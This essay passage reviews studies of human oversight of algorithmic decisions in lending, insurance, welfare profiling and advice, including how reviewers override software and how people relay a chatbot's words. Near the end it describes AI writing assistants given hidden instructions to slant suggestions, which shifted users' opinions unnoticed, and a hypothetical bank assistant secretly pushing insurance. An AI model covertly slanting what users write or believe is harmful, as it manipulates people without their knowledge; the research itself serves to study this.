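Employees may also follow the system to avoid blame. According to Kahn and colleagues, psychologists have consistently found that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If the adviser gets the woman on parental leave her loan by the manual route and the woman defaults, the file will show who argued for the exception. If the adviser follows the red light instead, no one will ever find out that the woman would have repaid. The adviser therefore risks blame mostly when she helps people whom the system would refuse, and she may follow the system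 even when she is fairly sure it is wrong. This isn't automation bias, because her judgment is intact, so teaching her about automation bias wouldn't change what she does.

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns nH Predict, software from a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the software's prediction, that they later tightened the target to 1 percent, and that employees who strayed from it risked dismissal. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the report is accurate and the target applied patient by patient, employees had almost no say in how long a stay lasted. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a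 guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

That same month, the families of two deceased patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and knew it was unreliable, since patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time. That figure, even if correct, isn't the software's error rate, because by the plaintiffs' own account only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to go ahead. He decided only which claims the court could hear, not how the insurer had used the software.

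### How to read an override rate

Poland's job centres are often cited as proof that staff simply follow the system's output. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A member of staff interviewed each person at a computer, the system scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for. The questions sounded open but had fixed answers. HIIG mentions 22 possible answers to the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. The system put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

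Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. An employee willing to change the profile was therefore an important safeguard. Staff were allowed to change it, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases.

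Staff may have been rubber-stamping the system's output, but we can't tell from six overrides per 1,000 people alone, because the right number of overrides depends on how often the system was wrong. If it misplaced 6 people in 1,000, six overrides could have corrected every mistake. If it misplaced 50, six overrides corrected at most 12 percent of the mistakes, and if it misplaced 300, at most 2 percent. Staff could also have changed six correct profiles and corrected none of the wrong ones.

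Staff who rarely change the system's profiles may still distrust it. In the government's evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent concluded that it should change. Many centres evidently disliked the system, yet their staff left its profiles alone. Automation bias alone explains this poorly. Caseload, fear of blame, or a feeling that none of the three profiles was worth arguing over could account for it.

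Some disagreement may also be missing from the statistics, because the employee who conducted the interview helped to decide which of the 22 answers fitted best. If she thought someone belonged in the second profile, she could pick the answer that led to it, and no override would be recorded.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret. Staff who override a third of the recommendations may be correcting a poor system's mistakes or replacing a good system's recommendations with worse decisions. To find out which, an office needs a sample of cases in which caseworkers recorded their own decisions before seeing the system's, and an independent way to establish who was right. Collecting the sample is easy, but establishing who was right is difficult in lending, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It is perhaps harder still for Polish job centres, where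 the profile decided what help people could get, so a person who stayed unemployed in the third profile might have found work with the help available in the second.

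## Whether review by staff corrects errors, and what has been tried to improve it

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose a share e of a system's outputs is wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of the wrong outputs, and they mistakenly reverse a share f of the right ones. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Review by staff can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an office uses an automated system for 10,000 cases, and 500 of its outputs, or 5 percent, are wrong. If reviewers correct 30 percent of the wrong outputs, they remove 150 errors. If they also reverse 2 percent of the 9,500 right ones, they add 190 errors, which brings the total to 540.

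The reviewers do badly because they have 19 chances to spoil a right result for every chance to fix a wrong one. With more accurate software, the odds against them get worse:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Right outputs for each wrong one | Share of errors reviewers must correct to break even, if they reverse 2% of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | more than 100%, so impossible |
| 5% | 19 | 38% |
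| 10% | 9 | 18% |
| 20% | 4 | 8% |
| 50% | 1 | 2% |

Staff can easily improve on a system that makes many errors. In Michigan, 93 percent of MIDAS's automated fraud findings were wrong, so staff could have reduced the number of errors by reversing half of the findings at random.

The reviewers' skill is fixed in the table, but it probably falls as the software gets better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people make less effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to a worse joint result.

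The inequality holds exactly when more than half of the overrides are right, so an office can find out whether review helps without measuring e, d and f. In the example, staff overrode 340 outputs, and 150 of those overrides, or 44 percent, were right. The office could estimate this percentage from a sample of overrides, but the sample would not include any of the 350 errors that staff did not override.

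The inequality also treats every error as equally serious. At the invented bank, a bad loan costs 25 times what a good loan earns, so reviewers who prevent a few bad loans can save the bank money even if they also turn away quite a few good customers. It's also hard to say which red lights were errors. If an analyst overrides the red light for the woman on parental leave and she repays, that doesn't prove the light wrong, because the bank's reason for it was the average loss on applicants like her. Lenders therefore do better to compare the money they earn with and without the overrides.

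### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that has used loan officers, software, and then both to decide on loans to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software alone made them from 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers from other institutions and gave them the final say. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. Competition was also pushing it towards a wider range of businesses, for which it expected personal knowledge to matter more.

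Under the new arrangement, a customer officer helps the applicant fill in the application. The software combines the answers with more than 20,000 variables from other sources and recommends approval or refusal. Even when it recommends refusal, it also recommends an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer can change any part of the recommendation and must record the reasons. This officer has more information, more authority and much more time than an adviser at a German bank who sees a red light.

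Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers granted credit lines of 161,846 yuan, compared with the software's recommendation of 126,947. They also charged 14.5 percent interest instead of 18.2 and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9 percent more than the estimated 12,109 on the software's terms. But in about 43 percent of cases, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

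The figure for the software is hypothetical, because no one borrowed on its terms. Chen and colleagues scaled each loan to the amount the software had recommended and assumed that the borrower's repayment record would have been the same. For the 61 percent of loans that the software had recommended refusing, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, but they used the repayment record of the original borrower. The figure therefore leaves out any benefit from refusing borrowers who later failed to pay.

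That probably makes little difference at this company, which nearly always recovers at least the sum it lent. But if almost everyone repays, a lender can increase its profit by lending more, and Chen and colleagues find that the difference in loan amounts explains most of the difference in profit. The officers may have lent more than the software without being any better at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

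Pressure on borrowers also helps explain the high recovery rate. According to Chen and colleagues, China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives, acquaintances and business partners to shame the borrower into paying. A loan recovered this way can still count as profitable. The study measures how much review benefited the lender, which doesn't show that borrowers benefited too.

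The study also cannot show whether the officers treated applicants fairly. It covers only approved loans, because data protection law forbids the company to keep information on people it turned down. Chen and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't affect their comparison, because the company told them that officers rarely refuse a loan the software has approved. If so, the missing applicants are those whom both the software and the officer refused, and the officers changed nothing for them. That is a reasonable defence of the profit figures, but the study still cannot detect cases where the software refused an applicant unfairly and the officer agreed.

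### What made the officers' changes better or worse

The officers' changes added an average of about 210 yuan to profit per 100,000 lent, but the gain varied widely between cases. The table below converts some of the study's estimates into the same unit. Each figure shows how much larger or smaller the gain was when the circumstance applied.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officers' contribution, per 100,000 yuan lent |
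|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family would support the borrower | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
| Officer wrote unusually long comments | +370 |
| Existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +220 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1,000 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −700 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | −1,470 |
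| Officer asked for information the software had already processed | −480 |
| Officer decided at one of the busiest hours of the day | −230 |
| Officer decided on a working day close to a holiday | −380 |

The gains come with what economists call soft information, which is hard to enter in a form. One officer wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another learned that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation that was now finished. The employer's letter in the parental leave case is similar information.

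The losses came partly from the officers' own interests. An officer might go easy on a borrower from the same hometown, and an officer who had fallen behind colleagues had a reason to approve doubtful loans. The company encouraged officers to compete by showing everyone's progress on a screen in real time. The hometown effect was larger but applied to only 5 percent of the loans, while 41 percent came from officers who were behind.

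Chen and colleagues attribute the losses on borrowers with several lenders to algorithm aversion. They argue that software handles complicated finances well, so an officer who changes its terms in such a case is probably overconfident. They give the same explanation for officers who ask for documents the software has already processed. This is the weakest part of the study, since neither measure records what an officer thought of the software. An officer may ask for a business permit because something in the interview sounded wrong. The evidence on fatigue is also indirect, because it relies on the time and date.

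### Giving lenders more discretion, or none

A randomized experiment offers better evidence that discretion itself can help. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, worked with a platform that scores business customers for suppliers who sell on credit. The platform recommends how much credit to give each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount.

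The working paper, *Machine + Man* (2019), reports that the experiment involved 428 suppliers. They had already been departing from the recommendations, by 62 percent on average, but those with the slider increased their departures by 18 percent more than the others did. Without lending more in total, they made many small cuts and used the money for a smaller number of large increases, often for customers with lower scores. In the following months, their customers' credit risk fell more than in the other group, and their sales orders rose more. The published version reports stronger effects in competitive markets and among customers without social media accounts, about whom the software presumably had less information.

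Costello and colleagues suggest that the suppliers used private knowledge of their customers. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts this because the additional departures were concentrated on newer customers, about whom a supplier has had little time to learn. He considers whether the slider worked by drawing attention to the credit line, in which case the improvement may have come from making suppliers think about a number they would otherwise have accepted. A bank could use either effect, but it would need to know which one was at work, because hiring people with local knowledge costs much more than adding a slider to a screen.

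Software can also do very well without people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares human and automated underwriting of car loans in a randomized experiment. Loans underwritten by software earned 10.2 percent more profit than those underwritten by people, and their default rates were 6.8 percent lower. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. The gap was also wider where underwriters had more reason to put their own interests first.

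The car-loan result doesn't contradict the findings from the Chinese lender or the slider experiment, because the people in the car-loan study decided in place of the software, whereas the Chinese loan officers and the suppliers could see the software's recommendation. But it counts against sending all the difficult cases to a person. Handing over a difficult case, such as a yellow light, makes sense if the person can find out something new about it. If she has only the same file as the software, she may well do worse.

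*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in medicine. Radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but they did when they received contextual information that the AI lacked.

Staff can also use such information to correct the software's inputs instead of overriding its outputs. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises an experiment at an American car-parts chain in which staff adjusted the inputs to an inventory system's forecasts, and profits rose by 4.92 percent on average. The adjustments helped most with products that had high margins, had little sales history or came from large suppliers. Similarly, an adviser could be allowed to enter the usual salary of the woman on parental leave and note the date it resumes. The software would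 then apply its ordinary rules to better data, so nobody would have to argue for an exception.

### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

Reviewers could improve a lender's profits and still fail to correct discrimination, or add to it. *Disparate Interactions*, a 2019 paper by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, reports an experiment on the risk scores that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to predict defendants' behaviour. People who saw the risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor judges of its accuracy and of their own. The score also affected their estimates differently by race, leading to higher ones for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The participants weren't judges, who have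 training and must answer for their decisions, so the experiment shows a danger but not how common it is in court.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in banking or human resources in Germany and Italy. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They did sums for five minutes. They also borrowed 100 units of play money, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would do well at the sums and who would return the money.

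Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times and was paid according to the applicants' real performance. About a third had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so they could see that women lost marks because of their gender.

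The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without an AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. Neither the warning nor the visible grades prevented these biases.

The professionals often overrode the AI's recommendations, so automation bias describes these results poorly. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were two steps apart, the professionals chose the one with the better grade only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But they were no more likely to override a system that discriminated than one that didn't, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination.

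Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, with or without an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that prejudiced people used a neutral AI as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, a possibility that had worried them.

Afterwards, 13 of the participants gave interviews or joined workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that nobody told them how their decisions turned out. The remarks of so few volunteers can't explain what 1,411 people did, but they suggest that a bank shouldn't expect an adviser to challenge a discriminatory score on her own initiative, especially if the bank has told her that following the score is good for business.

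### Explaining the output to staff

The grades in Gaudeul and colleagues' study were a kind of explanation, but the professionals still discriminated. Other research on explanations is mixed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that explanations do not consistently improve the joint performance of people and AI, and that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when the rationale does not identify what the recommendation actually depended on.

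An explanation can also bring a reviewer's beliefs into conflict with the software's reasoning. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) discusses a loan reviewer who believes that a low income means a high risk, but infers from the software's output that time in the job is what matters. An explanation that spells this out makes the conflict more noticeable. In the paper's field experiment, explanations intensified such conflicts and affected the quality of people's decisions.

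The most encouraging evidence is a field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), *The Power of Disagreement*, in which evaluators assessed loan applications together with an algorithm. Some evaluators had more information about the applicant than others, and some could see the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations of these conditions, people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

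Evaluators who saw the rationale could notice contradictions in it, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan alongside mostly favourable facts about the applicant. These contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm and, more importantly, to disagree when it was wrong. Tian Lu of Arizona State University told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that showing the rationale made overrides more accurate without greatly increasing their number. Evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. In the terms used above, d rose, and f didn't rise enough to cancel the benefit.

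In Lu's account of the study, the researchers varied what the evaluators could see, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. The university's article instead introduces the study as evidence that loan officers decide better when someone encourages them to question the AI. The experiment didn't test telling staff to be more sceptical, and a bank that did so might get more overrides of both right and wrong outputs.

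Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators decided significantly better when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. This combination also reduced gender bias. Lu and Zhang also worked on *The Power of Disagreement*, which examines the same two factors, so this result is not fully independent confirmation.

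Staff may need to know what information the software lacks more than how it weighs the information it has. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to settle on a fixed compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's. If an adviser with this habit put a customer's default risk at 2 percent and the software put it at 6, she would settle on 4 percent. She would do so whether her estimate came from an employer's letter that the software had not seen or only from a pleasant impression of the customer. She would therefore give her own view too little weight when she had the letter and too much when she had only the impression.

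In their experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this tendency. At a bank, the adviser's screen could show that the system considers current income but not future income, so she would know that the letter contains new information. Adding this would cost almost nothing. However, the experiments were about predicting demand, and nobody in them had to justify an exception to a credit department.

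### Deciding before seeing the output

A more demanding remedy is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the software's output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 participants, along with designs that made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Such designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so employers who use them should expect staff to look for ways around them.

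Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't protect people completely. The West Point cadets and the pathologists all did so, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. In a second paper from 2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting risk scores for pretrial release and for loans. Some improved people's predictions, but none enabled participants to tell how accurate the score was or adjust their reliance on it accordingly.

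The main drawback is time. If an unaided decision takes ten minutes, 10,000 of them take almost 1,700 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. A bank that bought software to save this work will not want its staff to do all of it.

The bank could ask for independent decisions on a sample of cases, which would also help it measure how well its reviewers catch errors. But the sample would have to be large. With an error rate of 5 percent, 500 cases contain about 25 errors. If reviewers catch 30 percent of those, the true share they catch could easily be between 12 and 48 percent. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the bank would need about 320 errors, or around 6,500 cases.

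### Pay, feedback and boredom

Reviewers might also do better if their employer rewarded good decisions. Before 1 July 2024, the Chinese lender did not formally consider loan quality when it judged its loan officers. From that date, it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous twelve months.

Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year. After the pay rules changed, information about a borrower's family and business prospects contributed more to profit, and shared hometown ties did less damage. But losses linked to algorithm aversion and losses among officers who had fallen behind both grew, and losses linked to fatigue became significant. Officers with more at stake in each decision apparently trusted themselves more and got more tired. The comparison has no control group, and around the same time the company separated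 the loan officers' department from the one that looks for customers, so the new pay rules may not explain all of these differences.

Feedback can reduce overconfidence. In an online experiment with 754 managers (Dargnies and colleagues, 2024, described in the same *Management Science* introduction), the share who left hiring decisions to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 percent once managers learned how well they had performed. Greater reliance on the algorithm helps if it makes better decisions than the managers, but it will also spread any discriminatory mistakes the algorithm makes.

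Most of these experiments were short, while a reviewer may do the job for years. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

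In a follow-up study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) observed eight university tutors doing real work for three months. Each week, the tutors had to comment on at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. They disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their comments had any effect. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing function, which gave them some sense of community. The tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered. The university had used the comments to update the assistant only once during the study, so no interface could have shown them regular results.

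We can't conclude much about banks from eight tutors in one course, but a bank adviser who reports a mistaken red light may be in the same position as those tutors. Unless the bank changes the scorecard, she will see the same mistake with the next customer on parental leave.

### Whether oversight should have to prove itself

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), for which he collected the policies mentioned earlier, Ben Green draws on research of this kind to argue that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He says the policies then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public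 should then be able to review this case before the agency goes ahead.

If an agency cannot show that human review works, Green would have it give up the algorithm, or at least stop using that review to justify it. The best reply is that an agency under pressure to save money might instead keep the algorithm and drop the staff. That can lead to more errors. Michigan's reviewers did poorly, but the fraud findings that nobody reviewed were wrong about twice as often. A rule that requires evidence for human review should therefore require at least as much for automation without it.

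It is also hard to prove in advance that oversight will work in a particular office. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues cite an argument by Sterz and colleagues that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the system, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job well. Most of these depend on local conditions such as caseload and pay. A laboratory test might show that staff can recognise errors, but not whether they still do so at the end of a long week, or when an override requires half an hour of paperwork. Reviewers can also help in ways that don't show up in an error count, such as by listening to someone who would otherwise have nobody to complain to.

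Green's argument still holds where an institution says that its staff catch the system's errors. The institution is in the best position to test that factual claim, and it doesn't need complete proof at the start. It could introduce review in stages, as Costello and colleagues did when they gave the slider to half the suppliers, and make continued use depend on the results. Agencies that decide about benefits or fraud could have independent experts re-examine a sample of overrides and count how many were right. A small office would need a long time to collect enough overrides, since even 340 are barely enough to distinguish a success rate of 44 percent from one of 50 percent.

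To check whether analysts are right to overrule the software, a bank can start with the loans they granted to customers the software had rejected, because it will eventually know whether those loans made money. It can't see this when an analyst refuses a customer whom the software would have accepted. To find out, it would have to grant some of those loans anyway and accept the losses if the analyst is right.

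## How a human messenger changes the effect of a machine's message

A banker who never alters the software's output can still change its effect, because customers may accept advice more readily when a person backs it. Refusals are a poor test of this because customers can't choose whether to follow them. The best evidence from a bank therefore concerns investment advice, which customers can ignore.

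### A banker has the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at two branches of a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million old loans to predict which borrowers would default. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the network's estimate of the risk. The bankers had the final say on whether to recommend each loan, and agreed with the network's recommendation 70 percent of the time. They did not measurably improve or worsen the advice. Their recommendations differed in accuracy from the network's by about three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

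In autumn 2021, research assistants approached customers at the branches. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before receiving advice and once after. At least a tenth of the customers would receive real money based on one of their decisions, chosen at random. The analysis covers 130 people in three groups. The researchers told 45 of them that the advice came from an AI, and 42 that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and made the final decision. The other 43 received the same advice as the second group, but the researchers presented it as the manager's own and didn't mention the AI.

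On four of the ten loans, the AI's advice and the joint advice were identical. Customers followed this advice in 68.3 percent of decisions when it came from the AI alone, and in 79.2 percent when a manager had made the final decision. After adjusting for differences between customers, including their first decisions, Yang and colleagues estimated the gap at 15.5 percentage points.

Customers who had heard only of the manager followed the advice about as often as those who also knew of the AI. Hiding the AI would therefore have brought the bank no obvious benefit, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

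These customers read the advice on a screen, under a label and a description of where it came from, and no manager spoke to them. The experiment measures the effect of believing that a banker is involved. An adviser who explains the advice in her own words might have more or less influence than a label.

### Whether the customers were better off

Greater influence isn't in itself harmful, since people benefit from following good advice. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were 45 percent higher with the joint advice than with the AI's, mainly because customers followed the joint advice more closely on risky loans.

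But the gain depends on very few loans. The messenger's effect can be separated from the message's only on the four loans where both groups received the same advice. The paper's list of loans shows that this advice was right all four times, compared with seven times out of ten overall, so customers who followed it more closely were bound to do better. Only two of the four loans were risky, and in both cases the advice was not to invest and the borrower later defaulted.

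The 45 percent figure is also easy to misread, because it comes from a logarithmic calculation that gives total losses very heavy weight. If a defaulted loan returned nothing, customers could have produced the whole effect by avoiding about eight such losses in every 100 decisions. That is still a decent gain, worth roughly €8 for each €100 at stake.

If the advice had been to buy those two loans, the same trust would have cost the customers money. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a human in the loop can lead people to rely too much on poor advice. This could happen to the woman on parental leave. If her adviser presents the red light as the bank's considered view, she may be less likely to mention her employer's letter than if she had read the refusal on a website. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody in it received a refusal.

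### Why people followed the banker

The field experiment does not establish what caused the gap, partly because customers read different descriptions of their advisers. Customers in both groups with a manager read that the manager's pay gave no incentive to mislead them, but customers advised by the AI alone read no such assurance. This difference could account for some of the gap.

The researchers therefore ran an online experiment in 2024 and analysed answers from 87 German-speaking participants. This time everyone received the same advice, the descriptions were similar, and everyone learned that the adviser was right about 70 percent of the time. Participants followed the advice in 71 percent of decisions when a banker was involved and in 65 percent when it came from the AI alone. After adjustments, the gap was about seven percentage points, less than half the gap at the bank.

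Yang and colleagues attribute the result to "emotional trust", roughly how comfortable a person feels relying on an adviser. Participants who had been unsure of their first decisions reported more emotional trust when a banker was involved, and those who reported more of it followed the advice more often. A belief that bankers predict better doesn't explain the result. Before finding out who would advise them, participants guessed that an AI would be right close to 70 percent of the time and that a banker would be right significantly less often.

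This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The study measured emotional trust with two questions, which participants answered after making their final decisions. Someone who has just followed an adviser has a reason to report trusting that adviser, so the reported trust may partly result from following the advice. The researchers also tested whether a banker made uncertain participants more willing to share responsibility or give up control, and found no significant effect.

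People don't always prefer a human adviser. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another participant, and the researchers truthfully told them which. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed what they did with the money. The human advisers were strangers on a screen with no professional standing, and how much to give to charity is a question of values. A customer worried about a risky investment may prefer to talk to her own bank's manager than to a stranger or a chatbot.

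### A person who speaks a chatbot's words

The researchers hid the AI's involvement from some of the savings-bank customers, but the rest knew who had advised them. Psychologists have gone further and hidden the source of every word a person says.

In the late 1970s, Stanley Milgram, best known for his obedience experiments, began studying pairs in which one person wore an earpiece and repeated, almost immediately, whatever someone in another room said. He called such a pair a "cyranoid", after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play gives a handsome but tongue-tied nobleman the words to court a woman. In one trial, Milgram supplied the answers that 11- and 12-year-old children gave in interviews with teachers, and none of the teachers noticed that the children weren't speaking for themselves.

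In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg". Some participants heard trained graduate students speak the chatbot's replies aloud, while others read replies as text. The three experiments differed in what participants knew beforehand.

| What participants knew | Result | Replies as text | Replies from a person |
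|---|---|---|---|
| One of two partners was a chatbot | Correctly picked out the human partner | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| The partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot | Thought the partner was pretending | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Nothing about chatbots | Felt they had talked to a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

The third experiment is the closest to ordinary life. Participants expected to talk for ten minutes with a stranger who was also taking part in the study. A researcher in the next room typed what the participant said into one of three chatbots and read the reply into a microphone, and the stranger, a student, repeated it. Replies took four to six seconds on average.

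Listeners noticed that something was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the student an average of 2.7 for seeming human-like, about the same as readers gave the text. They also felt less comfortable than the readers did. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script. When asked what the study was about, some thought it tested how people deal with someone who is shy or has a disability such as autism. *The Body That Speaks*, a later account by the same researchers, adds that people tended to see an echoborg as either an actor or someone with a disorder such as social anxiety. They blamed the chatbot's failings on the woman in front of them because they had no reason to look for another source.

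In the third experiment, the student knew that a chatbot was supplying her words, but the listener didn't. A customer is in the listener's position when an adviser reads out a chatbot's explanation as if it were her own. So is anyone who gets a phone call from a person using a script that an AI agent sent.

The chatbots of 2015 were far weaker than today's. Listeners found the student so odd because the chatbot lost track of the conversation and couldn't repair misunderstandings. A current system would give them much less reason for suspicion, so their experience might resemble that of Milgram's teachers, who heard a competent adult speaking through a child and accepted what they heard. This is an inference from the two results, since Corti and Gillespie had no such system to test. They also measured only whether people detected the chatbot, not whether people were more likely to believe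 or obey it when a person spoke its words.

### Writers who don't notice the slant

An employee who drafts a letter with an AI writing assistant knows that software is helping her, but she may not realise that its suggestions are slanted, and may pass the slant on in her letter.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had added instructions that made the assistant suggest arguments for social media to some of them and arguments against it to the rest.

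Independent judges then labelled each sentence of the posts. Participants whose assistant made suggestions favouring social media were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that it is good for society. Suggestions opposing social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. The effect was largest among those who rushed, but people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still leaned towards the view in the suggestions.

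The writers' own views also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount. Simply having an assistant can't explain these opposite shifts, so the assistants' slant must have caused them.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Ten percent of those whose views matched the suggestions recognised this, as did 30 percent of those who disagreed with them. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 34 percent of participants who agreed with the suggestions and 20 percent of those who disagreed thought that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

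The researchers chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, and 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. An ordinary product would probably have a weaker effect, but it would still have some, because even an assistant that avoids politics has to choose which examples and arguments to offer, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out. A company can also add a slant deliberately, with a line or two of hidden instructions. For instance, a bank could make its assistant favour payment protection insurance, and an adviser who used the assistant to write to customers might come to recommend the insurance sincerely.

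A larger study supports the main result on more contentious questions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a study that appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The attitudes participants expressed in their writing and in a later survey moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The news aggregator Particle.news, in its summary *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and adds that opinions moved even when people didn't accept the suggested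 text.

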